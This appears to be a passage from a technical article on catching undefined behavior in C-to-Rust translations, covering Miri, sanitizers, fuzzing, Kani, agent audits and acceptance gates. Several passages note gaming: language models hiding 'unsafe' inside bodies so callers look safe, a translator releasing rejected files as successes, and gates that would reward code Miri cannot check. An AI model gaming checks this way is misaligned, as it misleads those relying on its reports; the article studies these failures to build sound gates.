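unsafe fn end_session(s: *mut Session, close: bool, log: bool) {
    if close {
        drop(Box::from_raw(s));
    }
    if log {
        println!("session {} ended", (*s).id);
    }
}
```

One test sets only `close` and another sets only `log`. Together they run every line and try both outcomes of each condition, and neither triggers undefined behavior. A call that sets both frees the session and then reads from it. With ten such conditions in a row, two tests can still cover every line, but there are 1,024 paths through the function.

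Detecting undefined behavior can depend on the input values as well as the path taken. In the `running_sum` example, the test with the two-element array executes every line of the function but passes under Tree Borrows. Detection can also depend on the state left by earlier calls, as in the hash table.

Tests carried over from C are also weak because they were written to cover the C program's branches. Suppose a C checksum function reads one byte at a time, and its tests use short strings. When translating the function to Rust, a language model might add a faster branch for inputs of 64 bytes or more, which reads eight bytes at once through a `*const u64`. This is UB whenever the address isn't aligned. The old tests cover all of the C function but never enter the new branch.

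Some new branches are in the standard library, not the translated file. If the model replaces a fixed C array with a `Vec`, one of these branches determines whether adding an element moves all the others to a new block of memory. A move leaves existing raw pointers into the `Vec` dangling, but a coverage report for the translation can show 100% whether or not a move ever happened. Tests therefore need inputs chosen for the Rust code, including some large enough to make its collections reallocate.

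### Fuzzing with a sanitizer, then replaying in Miri

A fuzzer generates inputs automatically. It runs the program on each one, keeps those that reach new code, and changes them slightly to make more. Jung and colleagues write that Miri is too slow for typical fuzzing setups, but a gate can divide the work:

1. Build the translation with AddressSanitizer and fuzz it.
2. Reduce the saved inputs to a small set that reaches the same code.
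3. Run that set in Miri.

At 20 milliseconds per input, a fuzzer on one core can try 4.3 million inputs in a day. If 300 remain after the reduction, replaying them in Miri takes 50 minutes at 10 seconds each.

*Crustify* (2026) describes language-model agents that write safe Rust bindings for C libraries. These agents also use both the sanitizers and Miri to catch regressions and to reproduce the flaws they find.

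The reduction can discard the inputs that Miri needs to detect undefined behavior. For the slice version of `add_into`, a call with separate arrays and a call with overlapping arrays run the same lines, so a program that selects inputs by coverage may keep only one. If it keeps the separate arrays, neither AddressSanitizer nor Miri will report anything, even though the fuzzer tried an overlapping call.

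To prevent this, the test program that receives the fuzzer's inputs can place both arrays in one buffer, at positions the fuzzer chooses, and include a branch that runs only when they overlap. The overlap then counts as new coverage, so the reduction keeps at least one input with overlapping arrays. Replaying a random sample of the discarded inputs also helps.

Fuzzing finds many bugs in Rust libraries. Yin, Feng and colleagues (2024) report that FRIES, a tool that generates test programs for fuzzing based on how other projects use a library, found 130 bugs in 20 well-known libraries, 84 of them previously unknown. These numbers don't show how many more bugs a replay in Miri would find. A pipeline can measure this for its own translations by counting the inputs that pass under AddressSanitizer and fail in Miri. If there are none after several hundred translations, the replay time may be better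 used for more fuzzing or for inputs aimed at the aliasing rules.

### Safe functions that safe code can misuse

Fuzzing a translated program varies its input, but usually not the way one function calls another. This is a serious gap for libraries, because other people will write new callers. Here is a made-up translation of a C function that reads one pixel of a grayscale image:

```rust
pub fn pixel(image: &[u8], width: usize, x: usize, y: usize) -> u8 {
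    unsafe { *image.get_unchecked(y * width + x) }
}
```

The method `get_unchecked` leaves out the bounds check, which makes a busy loop faster. Every test uses coordinates inside the image, so all of them pass in Miri and under every sanitizer. But this call is UB:

```rust
let image = [0u8; 12];              // 4 pixels wide, 3 high
let p = pixel(&image, 4, 0, 3);     // reads element 12
```

The caller contains no unsafe code, so Rust guarantees that it can't have UB. The function breaks that guarantee and is therefore unsound. A function is sound if no safe caller can make it cause UB, whatever arguments the caller passes and in whatever order it makes its calls. This function is easy to fix, either by writing `image[y * width + x]`, which restores the bounds check, or by marking the function `unsafe`, which makes the caller responsible for the coordinates.

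Miri can show that a function is unsound if someone supplies a caller that triggers undefined behavior. In Miri's documentation, Jung and colleagues write that it "fundamentally cannot ensure that your code is *sound*", because it checks only particular executions.

Soundness matters less for a private function in a finished program, where all the callers are known. The C program may have worked for decades because every caller respected an unwritten rule. After translation, a programmer who sees a safe function may reasonably assume that the compiler enforces its rules. Language models make this problem more likely when a prompt asks for less unsafe code, because they can move `unsafe` from the function's signature into its body, which makes every caller look safe without changing what the function does.

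### Searching for the caller

Several tools try to find safe callers that cause UB. *SyRust* (2021) generates small Rust programs that call a library's public functions. Generating programs that compile is hard, so the tool turns Rust's ownership and type rules into logical constraints and solves them. It found four new bugs in 30 popular libraries. *Crabtree* (Takashima, Cho and Martins, 2024) combines this approach with fuzzing, using coverage to decide how to extend both the generated programs and their inputs. It found four memory-safety bugs in 30 libraries, and the libraries' developers accepted all four. Both tools run the generated programs in Miri.

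Static analysis can show where to look for UB. *UnsafeChecker* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that follows each value through a function's MIR and records its owner, validity and memory layout. The tool analyzed over 100,000 libraries in two days. The researchers inspected the 1,736 distinct warnings from about 10,000 of these libraries. They counted a warning as a bug only if they could write a program that called the library's safe public functions and made Miri report UB.

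This uncovered 114 bugs in 83 libraries. Developers or security experts had acknowledged 45 of them, and maintainers had fixed 27. The total includes a few memory leaks and arithmetic errors that are not undefined behavior. More than half of the 114 bugs were accesses outside an allocation, and in another 17, one piece of memory had two owners.

`emap` was one of the libraries in which a value ended up with two owners. It is a map whose iterator could free a value while looking for the next key. The iterator copied a slot's contents with `ptr::read` to check whether the slot was occupied. For a string, this copied the pointer to the text but not the text itself. Rust dropped the copy at the end of the function, which freed the text while the map still pointed to it. A safe program could read the freed memory just by asking for the first key and then reading its value.

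C programmers often copy structs this way. The copying is usually harmless because C doesn't free a struct's contents automatically. A translation can create the `emap` bug by keeping the copy and changing one of the struct's pointers into a `Box` or `String`.

Another bug, in `multiversx_chain_vm`, occurred only if a function supplied by the user panicked. The library made a temporary second owner of a value before calling the function. If the function panicked, Rust freed the value during clean-up and later freed it again through the original owner. Ordinary tests rarely include such a panic.

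The warnings alone are not enough to reject a translation. In a separate test with 53 known bugs, the tool found 36, and only 64 of its 124 warnings were correct. It also doesn't look for data races or analyze C code. But it took a median of 11.4 seconds on nine real projects, so a gate could use its warnings to choose which functions should get new tests in Miri.

### Agents as auditors

Momeu and Sen (2026) used language-model agents for this search in *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*. Most of the libraries they chose offer safe functions that call C or C++ code. The agents read the Rust and the foreign code, looked for rules that the Rust types didn't enforce, and wrote programs to break those rules.

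One example is `ssh2`, a library for secure remote connections. Its function `auth_methods` returns a string stored in a buffer that belongs to the C library. The next call frees this buffer, but the borrow checker lets the program keep the first string. A safe Rust program that calls the function twice and then prints the first result reads freed memory. Calling the function only once, as a normal program would, doesn't trigger the error.

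Across 16 widely used libraries, the agents found 225 cases of UB, and all but 23 needed no unsafe code in the caller. The evidence came from different tools:

| Tool that reported the error | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| AddressSanitizer | 119 |
| ThreadSanitizer | 22 |
| Miri | 14 |
| BorrowSanitizer | 13 |
| Other evidence, such as Valgrind or a crash | 57 |

Miri's small share reflects the choice of libraries, since it can't run most programs that call C. BorrowSanitizer confirmed aliasing errors in such programs.

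Momeu and Sen reported 83 of the agents' findings to maintainers, including some that were not UB. Maintainers fixed 26 and rejected none, and the rest were still open. The median audit cost $44.

They also studied the agents more closely in 24 audits of `git2`, a library for working with Git repositories. The audits produced 838 findings, and a language model judged only one of them false. The model read the code and the stored evidence but ran nothing, so the researchers had other agents rerun a random sample. In that sample, 33 findings had a complete program, and 31 of those programs gave the reported result.

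The audits were less consistent in what they found. Of 51 distinct defects that were not already public, 15 turned up in only one audit, so an agent's failure to find any defects is weak evidence that a library is sound. Several cheap audits together found more than any single one, and telling one of the models to aim for a certain number of findings made it search longer. When the instructions didn't ask for evidence, the agents often reasoned from the code without running any tools.

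A translation pipeline could use the same method on its own output. An agent would get the public functions of a translated library and try to write a caller that causes UB. The attribute `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` makes the compiler reject unsafe code in that caller, so the agent can't cause the UB with unsafe code of its own. Miri or a sanitizer then checks the result. The published numbers come from bindings in established libraries, so they don't predict how many bugs the method would find in translated programs.

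### Bounded model checking and proof

Even a good search for callers only tries some of them. A model checker such as Kani can cover all inputs of a limited size. It runs a function on symbolic values, which stand for every possible value at once, and asks whether any of them leads to an error. This is a test of `pixel` for Kani:

```rust
#[kani::proof]
fn check_pixel() {
    let image: [u8; 12] = kani::any();
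    let width: usize = kani::any();
    let x: usize = kani::any();
    let y: usize = kani::any();
    pixel(&image, width, x, y);
}
```

Kani checks all the coordinates and reports that the index can go past the end of the array, so nobody has to guess that `y = 3` is the case to try. The test does not cover images with 13 bytes, however.

Kani unrolls a loop up to a fixed limit and checks that no input needs more iterations. If one does, the proof fails. The user can then raise the limit, restrict the input, or write down a property that every iteration preserves. The last option removes the need for a limit.

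Cook, Delmas and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, report on the largest attempt so far to apply such tools to a library. The standard library has about 34,000 functions. In 16 months, contributors wrote 725 Kani tests by hand. The researchers then built a tool that generated 16,748 more, of which 11,970 passed:

| Kind of function | Passed | With a written contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
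| Safe, without unsafe blocks of its own | 10,194 | 67 |
| Safe, with unsafe blocks inside | 970 | 44 |
| Unsafe | 806 | 184 |

A contract states what a function requires from its callers and what it guarantees in return. Including the manual tests, the project checked 989 functions against contracts. This smaller number is more relevant to translated code, where an unsafe function usually depends on conditions such as a valid pointer and a correct length. In the table, 622 unsafe functions passed without a contract. Some may be harmless for every input, but others may be unsafe because of a rule that Kani doesn't check.

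Kani doesn't check the aliasing rules or look for data races, so a translation that passes in Kani still needs to be run under Miri. For example, Kani would miss the error in the slice version of `add_into` when both arrays are the same. According to Jung and colleagues, it also has no pointer provenance and rejects some uses of raw pointers that are not UB.

The automatic tool also skipped 17,207 functions. Over half were generic, meaning they work with many types, and another 22% had arguments that Kani couldn't generate, such as raw pointers and references. Most functions in C2Rust's style take raw pointers, so someone would have to write the tests by hand and decide which arrays the pointers refer to. If the test always creates two separate arrays, it never tries two pointers into the same array, and so misses the same case as an ordinary test.

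Some proof tools can cover inputs of any size. Contributors used one, VeriFast, on the standard library's linked list, which consists largely of raw pointers. They proved 19 functions directly, for lists of any length and any caller that compiles. They had to specify which part of the program owns each node, make small changes to the code, and use another tool to check that the changes preserved its behavior. The proof still doesn't fully cover the aliasing rules for mutable references.

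The project found no new memory-safety vulnerability in the standard library. Cook and colleagues take this as a sign that the existing tests, including years of runs in Miri, work well. A fresh translation has no such history of testing, so proof tools might find more there. The effort of using them is easiest to justify for a small piece of unsafe code that the rest of a translation depends on, such as a memory allocator or a buffer that many functions share.

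## Which defects each tool catches in translated code

This section compares the tools on the module below, an invented example of Rust translated from C. The module contains a growable byte buffer and a small message parser. The section adds ten defects to it, one at a time, and gives the expected result from each tool. These results come from documentation and from how the tools work, not from test runs.

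### The module

```rust
#[repr(C)]
pub struct Buf {
    name: [u8; 8],
    flags: u8,
    data: *mut u8,
    len: usize,
    cap: usize,
}

#[repr(u8)]
pub enum Kind { Ping = 0, Text = 1, Close = 2 }

static PUSHES: AtomicUsize = AtomicUsize::new(0);

unsafe fn grow(b: *mut Buf) {
    let cap = (*b).cap * 2;
    let data = libc::malloc(cap) as *mut u8;
    if data.is_null() { std::process::abort(); }
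    std::ptr::copy_nonoverlapping((*b).data, data, (*b).len);
    libc::free((*b).data as *mut libc::c_void);
    (*b).data = data;
    (*b).cap = cap;
}

pub unsafe fn push(b: *mut Buf, byte: u8) {
    if (*b).len == (*b).cap { grow(b); }
    *(*b).data.add((*b).len) = byte;
    (*b).len += 1;
    PUSHES.fetch_add(1, Ordering::Relaxed);
}

pub unsafe fn parse(b: *const Buf) -> Option<(Kind, u32)> {
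    if (*b).len < 5 { return None; }
    let kind = match *(*b).data {
        0 => Kind::Ping,
        1 => Kind::Text,
        2 => Kind::Close,
        _ => return None,
    };
    let size = ((*b).data.add(1) as *const u32).read_unaligned();
    if size as usize > (*b).len - 5 { return None; }
    Some((kind, size))
}
```

A message has one byte for its kind, four bytes for the size of its body, and then the body. Each test starts with an empty buffer and a 16-byte block from `malloc`.

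### Ten defects

In the heap overflow case, `push` compares `len` and `cap` with `>` instead of `==`. The buffer therefore grows one byte too late, and `push` writes the 17th byte just past the end of the block.

The overflow between struct fields comes from C's zero-terminated strings. A name with eight characters needs nine bytes:

```rust
let name = (&mut (*b).name).as_mut_ptr();
std::ptr::copy_nonoverlapping(src, name, 9);   // the final zero lands in `flags`
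```

For the use after free, a caller saves a pointer to the data and then adds a byte to a full buffer:

```rust
let first = (*b).data;
push(b, 0);                      // frees the old block
if *first == 2 { close(); }
```

In the uninitialized-read example, the C program fills each new block with zeros. A caller relies on this and raises `len` past the four size bytes without writing them. The translation uses plain `malloc`, so `parse` reads four uninitialized bytes.

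For the misaligned read, `parse` reads the size with `read` instead of `read_unaligned`. The size is stored one byte after the start of a block from `malloc`, so its address is always odd.

The invalid enum value appears if the translation replaces the `match` with a conversion, and a test sends a message that starts with 7:

```rust
let kind = std::mem::transmute::<u8, Kind>(*(*b).data);
```

The overlapping references need a function that takes two buffers and a caller that passes the same one twice:

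```rust
fn move_flags(dst: &mut Buf, src: &mut Buf) {
    dst.flags |= src.flags;
    src.flags = 0;
}

move_flags(&mut *b, &mut *b);
```

In C, this call is legal and clears the flags. In Rust, the compiler may assume that the two writes go to different bytes and reorder the writes, which would leave the flags set.

The out-of-bounds arithmetic is in a bounds check that C programmers often write in this form:

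```rust
let body = (*b).data.add(5);
if body.add(size as usize) > (*b).data.add((*b).len) { return None; }
```

If a damaged message gives a size of 1,000, `body.add` computes a pointer far outside the 16-byte block, which is already UB.

For the race, `PUSHES` becomes a `static mut` that `push` increments with `+= 1`, and two threads fill separate buffers.

The last defect is in a C function that the module calls to compute a checksum over `data` and `len`:

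```c
uint32_t checksum(const uint8_t *p, size_t n) {
    uint32_t sum = 0;
    for (size_t i = 0; i <= n; i++) sum += p[i];   // should be i < n
    return sum;
}
```

### What each tool should report

The table assumes that a test triggers the defect. An asterisk marks a result inferred from how the tool works. The other results come from Jung and colleagues, Rust's sanitizer documentation, and *Crustify*, which states that no standard sanitizer checks the aliasing rules.

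| Defect | Miri, Stacked Borrows | Miri, Tree Borrows | AddressSanitizer | MemorySanitizer | ThreadSanitizer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heap overflow | caught: outside the allocation | caught: outside the allocation | caught: hits the redzone | missed\*: no bounds check | missed\*: no bounds check |
| Overflow between fields | caught\*: the reference covers only `name` | missed\*: same allocation | missed\*: no redzone between fields | missed\*: no bounds check | missed\*: no bounds check |
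| Use after free | caught: dead allocation | caught: dead allocation | caught: block in quarantine | sometimes\*: freed bytes count as uninitialized | sometimes\*: access looks like a race with `free` |
| Uninitialized read | caught: at the read | caught: at the read | missed\*: the bytes are accessible | caught: when `parse` compares the size | missed\*: no record of initialization |
| Misaligned read | caught: odd address | caught: odd address | missed\*: the bytes are accessible | missed\*: the bytes are initialized | missed\*: only one thread |
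| Invalid enum value | caught: no variant 7 | caught: no variant 7 | missed: no type check | missed: no type check | missed: no type check |
| Overlapping `&mut` | caught\*: at the call | caught\*: at the first write | missed: no aliasing check | missed: no aliasing check | missed: no aliasing check |
| Out-of-bounds arithmetic | caught: at `add` | caught: at `add` | missed\*: no access | missed\*: no access | missed\*: no access |
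| Race on a global | sometimes: depends on the schedule | sometimes: depends on the schedule | missed\*: does not compare threads | missed\*: does not compare threads | sometimes: depends on the schedule |
| Error in the C function | cannot run: stops at the call | cannot run: stops at the call | sometimes: full block, instrumented C | sometimes\*: partly filled block, instrumented C | missed\*: only one thread |

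Together, the three sanitizers miss five of the ten defects: the overflow between fields, the misaligned read, the invalid enum value, the overlapping references and the out-of-bounds arithmetic. The share of UB they miss in real translations may differ, because the table gives each defect one row and heap overflows may be much more common there than invalid enum values.

Stacked Borrows catches the overflow between fields only because the code creates a reference to `name`. If the translation takes the address with `&raw mut (*b).name` instead, Stacked Borrows should accept the write too. Chen and colleagues report that CROWN applies `&raw mut` to all mutable pointers before its analysis. Miri would therefore probably find fewer of these overflows in CROWN's output than in a translation that uses references.

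MemorySanitizer and ThreadSanitizer may catch the use after free as a side effect. MemorySanitizer marks freed heap memory as uninitialized, so it can report the branch on `*first`. ThreadSanitizer marks a freed block so that later accesses look like races. Rust's documentation doesn't list use after free for either tool, and both can miss it once the program reuses the memory, so neither replaces AddressSanitizer here.

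Which sanitizer catches the checksum error depends on how full the block is. If the block is full, the extra read hits a redzone, and AddressSanitizer reports it as long as clang added its checks to the C function. If the block is partly filled, the extra byte is inside the block but uninitialized. AddressSanitizer misses this error, but MemorySanitizer can report it when the program uses the sum.

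In a debug build, the standard library's checks should also stop the program at the misaligned read. Jung and colleagues also mention UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, which detects misaligned pointers and signed overflow in C. Rust's documentation doesn't list it among the Rust compiler's sanitizers, so a pipeline can use it only on code that is still in C.

### The tests and the C call matter as much as the tool

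Suppose the test suite writes one short, valid message with `push` and parses it. Of the nine defects in the Rust code, this test triggers only the misaligned read. The others need specific inputs:

- more than 16 bytes for the heap overflow
- a name with eight characters for the overflow between fields
- a saved pointer and a full buffer for the use after free
- a caller that skips the size bytes for the uninitialized read
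- an unknown kind for the invalid enum value
- the same buffer twice for the overlapping references
- a size beyond the end of the block for the bounds check
- two threads for the race

It is easy to write a bad test for the bounds check. An 8-byte message with a claimed body size of 6 bytes is invalid, and `parse` should reject it. But the computed pointer is still inside the 16-byte block, so the arithmetic is legal and Miri reports nothing. The test needs a claimed size of at least 12 bytes for Miri to report an error.

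A single C call can also prevent Miri from finishing most of the tests. If `push` calls the C checksum function for each byte, Miri stops in every test that adds a byte.

Besides replacing the C function during tests, a developer can rebuild the relevant part of the program in Rust. Yu and colleagues did this for the errors that CapsLock found, and used Miri to confirm that the simplified versions broke Rust's rules. This helps check a suspected error, but the developer has to know which details of the C code to keep.

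### Measurements on translated programs

In their experiment with buggy C programs from the Juliet suite, Chen and colleagues used both AddressSanitizer and Miri on the translated programs. To check whether a bug had survived translation, they ran the C and Rust programs under AddressSanitizer and compared the error traces by hand. If the traces differed or AddressSanitizer reported nothing, they judged the translation by separate criteria for each type of bug.

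Adding up their results for the four translators gives these totals:

| Bug in the C program | Translations that compiled | Bug still present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buffer overflow | 150 | 69 |
| Null pointer dereference | 149 | 58 |
| Use after free | 54 | 21 |
| Double free | 48 | 24 |
| Type confusion | 12 | 5 |

All 24 surviving double frees were in the output of CROWN and C2Rust-analyze, which rely on static analysis. The two tools that use a language model, C2SaferRust and FLOURINE, removed every double free. C2SaferRust did worse on buffer overflows and null pointers, mostly because it restores a function's original C2Rust code, including the original bug, if the model's version doesn't compile within five attempts.

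The choice of programs favors AddressSanitizer, because most of these bugs are memory errors it can detect. The suite was not designed to test Rust's aliasing rules or invalid enum values, so the table gives little evidence of how often translations have the defects that only Miri catches.

In 22 of the 116 C programs, the null pointer appears only if a memory allocation fails. Allocations almost never fail in an ordinary test, so AddressSanitizer reported nothing, and Miri wouldn't have either. The researchers inspected these translations by hand. A test could also trigger such bugs by replacing `malloc` with a version that returns null at a chosen call.

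Chen and colleagues used Miri only to search for new bugs that the translators had added. They first applied six rules from Clippy, Rust's standard tool for finding suspicious code. They also gave a language model the list of undefined behavior from Rust's documentation and let it run AddressSanitizer and Miri to check the possible defects it flagged. Because the model used these two tools only for that check, defects it didn't flag may have gone unnoticed. Chen and colleagues call their numbers a lower bound.

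C2Rust's own translation rules caused 19 of the 77 new bugs. Besides the `alloca` error, these included two common misuses of `transmute`. One turned a shared slice of bytes into a mutable slice. The other turned a slice of bytes into a slice of integers, which may be misaligned. AddressSanitizer can catch the `alloca` error, but catching the two slice conversions requires Miri. C2Rust 0.21.0 fixed several of the `transmute` patterns, so its current output should have fewer of these bugs.

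The paper doesn't say how many bugs Miri confirmed or how many translations it couldn't run. The second number may be high, because the test programs print their results through C helper functions.

### Measurements that don't run the code

Other studies measure the safety of translations from their source code. *AdaTrans* (2026), which presents a translator that repairs a language model's errors, counts the share of lines in unsafe blocks. This share was 97.94% for C2Rust. A language model without the repair system used unsafe blocks in 1.05% of its files, and AdaTrans's own translator also produced almost no unsafe blocks.

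These numbers help decide where to use Miri, but they don't show how many of C2Rust's unsafe lines are wrong. If a translation has no unsafe code of its own, the compiler already rules out nearly all undefined behavior, and the main thing left to check is whether the program behaves like the C original.

*LLM4C2Rust* (2026) also counts compiler errors as a measure of memory safety. One is E0133, which appears when code performs an unsafe operation outside an unsafe block. Putting the operation in an unsafe block removes the error but not any UB. Another is E0392, which reports an unused type or lifetime parameter and is unrelated to how the program uses memory.

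With the study's retrieval system, which gives the model extra reference material, o3-mini reduced the unsafe lines in a translation of the Unix tool `uniq` from 120 to 10. For `cat` and `tail`, the same system made at least one safety measure worse. The model often added `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`, but this didn't make its translations reliably safer.

None of these studies measures how often Miri or a sanitizer reports UB in a translation of ordinary, working C, or how often Miri can't finish the translation's tests. Those two rates would be the most useful numbers for planning a pipeline. Complete ports of C libraries such as bzip2, zlib and dav1d would be more realistic test cases than the Juliet programs. However, running the tools on a finished port would give too low a UB rate, because its developers have already fixed errors. Someone would need to run the tools on the first translation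 and record the results before repairing anything.

### Proving that a translation matches the C program

A translation without undefined behavior can still compute the wrong result. Translation validation looks for such errors by comparing each translated program with its source. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) presents R2C2, a tool that tries to prove that the two programs match on every permitted input.

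It proves refinement, which means that the Rust program can do only what the C program can do. If the C program has UB on some input, it may do anything on that input, so any behavior of the Rust program is acceptable there.

C and Rust have no common formal definition, so R2C2 compiles both programs to LLVM IR and compares them there. It works as follows:

1. A language-model agent matches the arguments of the two functions. For example, it pairs a C pointer and length with a Rust slice and treats both as the same abstract list.
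2. R2C2 compiles the programs and generates most of the proof from a template.
3. A second agent writes the missing part. For a loop, it has to find a condition that relates the two programs at the start of every iteration.
4. Rocq, a proof assistant, checks the result. The agent can't change the statement it has to prove, so a mistake by the agent can't turn into a false proof.
5. If the agent decides that a proof is impossible, it proposes an input on which the programs differ. R2C2 runs both programs on this input and discards it if the C side has UB.

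Kim and colleagues tested this on 519 small C programs, averaging 13.3 lines. They asked a language model, gpt-6-sol, to translate each program into safe, idiomatic Rust. R2C2 proved 486 of the translations correct. It reported a difference in 26 and failed on 7, which used features it doesn't support.

Only 3 of the 26 differences were real errors. In one, the C program stores the length of a string in a 32-bit `int`, so for a string of 2³² + 3 characters, the stored length is 3 and the program copies three characters. The Rust translation makes an array of the same small size but loops over the entire string, so it panics at the end of the array. In the other two, C's `calloc` returns null if the allocation fails, while Rust's `vec!` stops the program.

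Miri and the sanitizers would not report UB in any of these three translations, because the Rust programs stop in a defined way. A test could show the difference, but it would need a string of more than four gigabytes or a failed allocation.

The other 23 differences were false positives. The C programs had UB on the inputs in question, but it was no longer visible in the LLVM IR. Signed overflow caused 20 of the false positives. In one program, `sum + 1` overflows if `sum` is the largest `int`. The C standard allows any behavior in that case, but in the LLVM IR from clang, the result wrapped around to a negative number. R2C2 therefore checked the Rust program against a result that the C standard doesn't require. UB that disappears during compilation also makes sanitizers miss errors.

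Kim and colleagues also ran two earlier tools on the same translations. VERT combines random tests with bounded model checking, and RustAssure runs both programs on symbolic inputs:

| Tool | Accepted | Reported a difference | No result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R2C2 | 486 | 26 | 7 |
| VERT | 158 | 132 | 229 |
| RustAssure | 147 | 74 | 298 |

Acceptance by R2C2 is also stronger evidence, because the other two tools cover only some inputs and a limited number of loop iterations. VERT reported differences in 120 translations that R2C2 had proved correct, and none of the differences was real. In 65 cases, VERT had passed a function an array and an unrelated length, which made the function read outside the array. A fuzzing program for AddressSanitizer or Miri can easily do the same if it chooses the pointer and the length independently. The tools will then correctly report UB caused by the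 test rather than by the translation.

R2C2 averaged 23.3 minutes and $2.91 per translation, excluding the seven failures. The median was 13 minutes and $1.09, but one program with three nested loops took more than five and a half hours and cost $44.31. A cheaper model didn't necessarily save money. On seven difficult programs, gpt-6.1-terra cost an average of $40.77, while the more capable gpt-6.1-sol cost $27.29.

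The proofs depend on R2C2's descriptions of LLVM IR and of 74 C and Rust library functions. A mistake in one of these could let a wrong translation pass. R2C2 also assumes that the translation uses only safe Rust. It replaces `undef`, a marker for an undefined value, with zero or null in the Rust program's LLVM IR. This is harmless in safe code, which never reads such a value, but in unsafe code it could hide the uninitialized read in `parse`.

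R2C2 is therefore most useful for small functions without unsafe code, where Miri would find little. The buffer module uses raw pointers in every function, so it would still need testing with Miri and AddressSanitizer.

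## Using the tools as an acceptance test for generated translations

A pipeline that generates hundreds of translations produces too many tool reports for someone to read, so it needs a gate, a script that uses the reports to select which translations to accept or, in training, to reward. The hard part of writing a gate is handling inconclusive results.

*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) compared the published output of eleven LLM-based translators with the original C on new inputs. All eleven had released defective translations. The translators' own checks had accepted 86 of these, and in 81 of those cases the check had never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the defect. The study counts wrong outputs and crashes, not UB, but an acceptance test for UB can fail in the same ways.

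### The procedure

Before a translation arrives, the grader (whoever runs the gate) fixes everything that could change the result:

- one nightly compiler and the Miri version that comes with it
- the test inputs, with the C program's output for each
- the aliasing model, the seeds and all other options
- a time limit for each test
- the names of the tests that have to finish

The gate then builds the translation separately for each tool. On x86 Linux, the commands could look like this:

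```text
cargo test                                          # debug build
cargo test --target x86_64-unknown-linux-gnuasan
cargo test --target x86_64-unknown-linux-gnutsan    # if it uses threads
cargo test --target x86_64-unknown-linux-gnumsan    # if all C code has MSan

for seed in 0 1 2 3; do
  MIRIFLAGS="-Zmiri-tree-borrows -Zmiri-seed=$seed" \
    cargo miri nextest run --no-fail-fast
done
```

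Four seeds are only an example, and code with threads needs more.

If a language model repairs its translations using the gate's reports, the grader needs two sets of inputs, one for the repairs and one that stays hidden until the final decision. Otherwise the repairs may fit only the inputs that produced the reports. In Hassnain's survey of 34 translators, 25 run inputs during repair, but only six have reported results on inputs that the repair loop never used. According to Okhravi and colleagues, the TRACTOR benchmark gives a translator the C source and the files to build it, but not the test inputs or expected outputs.

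Hidden inputs also have to be varied. One of the eleven translators, ACTOR, used the hidden tests of a DARPA corpus and still counted 26 defective translations as correct. Fourteen of them differed from the original program only in how they parsed numbers. For example, C's `scanf` accepts a space before a number, while Rust's `parse` rejects it.

For each test and tool, the gate records the result, the running time and the full report. It should also store a hash of the source files it tested. Hassnain found that the translator FLOURINE had published 20 files as successes although its logs recorded them as rejected. In each case it had released the first attempt instead of the one that passed, and six of the 20 were defective.

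### What to run first

If an acceptance test stops at the first rejection, running its checks in a good order can save a lot of time. Suppose check A takes *a* seconds and rejects a fraction *p* of translations, while check B takes *b* seconds and rejects a fraction *q*. If the two checks reject independently, running A first takes *a* + (1 − *p*)*b* seconds on average, and running B first takes *b* + (1 − *q*)*a*. A should therefore go first if *a*/*p* is smaller than *b*/*q*.

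Suppose, with invented numbers, that AddressSanitizer takes 20 seconds per translation and rejects 5% of them, while Miri takes 10 minutes and rejects 10%. AddressSanitizer then takes 400 seconds per rejection on average and Miri takes 6,000, so AddressSanitizer should run first even though it rejects fewer translations.

This order is a reasonable start:

1. Compile the translation and search it for attributes that turn off checks.
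2. Run the tests in a debug build and compare the output with the C program's.
3. Run them with AddressSanitizer, and with ThreadSanitizer if the program uses threads.
4. Run the tests in Miri with one seed, shortest tests first.
5. Run MemorySanitizer, more seeds and the second aliasing model.

Compiling comes first because it takes little compute and rejects many translations. MemorySanitizer comes late because Miri already checks for uninitialized memory in every test it can run. If Miri can't run most of a translation's tests, MemorySanitizer should run earlier.

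The order saves no time on accepted translations, because they have to pass every check. The exception is a translation without unsafe code, for which the gate can skip most of step 4 when time is short and compare more outputs instead.

Stopping at the first rejection is less useful when the goal is to repair the translation and not just to accept or reject it, because the model could fix several errors at once given all the reports.

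### Five verdicts

The gate gives each test one of five verdicts under each tool:

| Verdict | What happened | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UB reported | the tool found UB in the translated code | reject |
| Test failed | the output was wrong, or the translation panicked or hung in a native build | reject |
| Unsupported | Miri reached an operation it can't run | unchecked |
| Timed out | the test finishes natively but not under the tool | unchecked |
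| Clean | the test finished with the right output and no report | checked |

The gate rejects a translation if any test fails or has UB, and accepts it only if every required test is clean. Any other result is incomplete, including runs in which a tool crashed or printed something the script doesn't recognize.

Reports of memory leaks, and of aliasing errors that appear only under Stacked Borrows, should go on a separate list instead of causing a rejection. If a reported error is in the test code, the grader has to fix the test and run it again.

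"Unsupported" and "timed out" mean that we don't know whether the rest of the test has UB. Counting them as passes would be wrong because some of these tests do have UB, as Yu and colleagues found with CapsLock. In training, it would also reward code that Miri can't check. If two translations have the same overlapping references, one that calls a C function just before using them would pass, while one written entirely in Rust would fail. Training reinforces whatever scored well, whether or not the model intends to avoid the check.

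Counting unsupported operations and timeouts as failures is also wrong. In the crates.io experiment, if a gate had rejected every library with UB, an unsupported operation or a timeout, 78% of the rejected libraries would have had no UB report. The gate would mostly have measured which operating system functions Miri supports. Training a model on such a gate could teach it to replace a call to `qsort` with its own sorting function, which may have new bugs. Timeouts also depend on how busy the machine is, so the same translation might pass one day and fail the next.

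If Miri's result is incomplete, the grader should raise the time limit, use a smaller input, or write a Rust replacement for the C function, depending on the cause. If none of this works, the sanitizer results are the best evidence available, and the grader should record that Miri didn't check those tests.

### A scored example

Take an invented C library with 20 tests, four of which open network sockets. No faithful translation could run these four in Miri, so the grader leaves them to the sanitizers and requires the other 16. The pipeline produces four translations, with these results in Miri:

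| Translation | Clean | UB reported | Test failed | Unsupported | Timed out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| D | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

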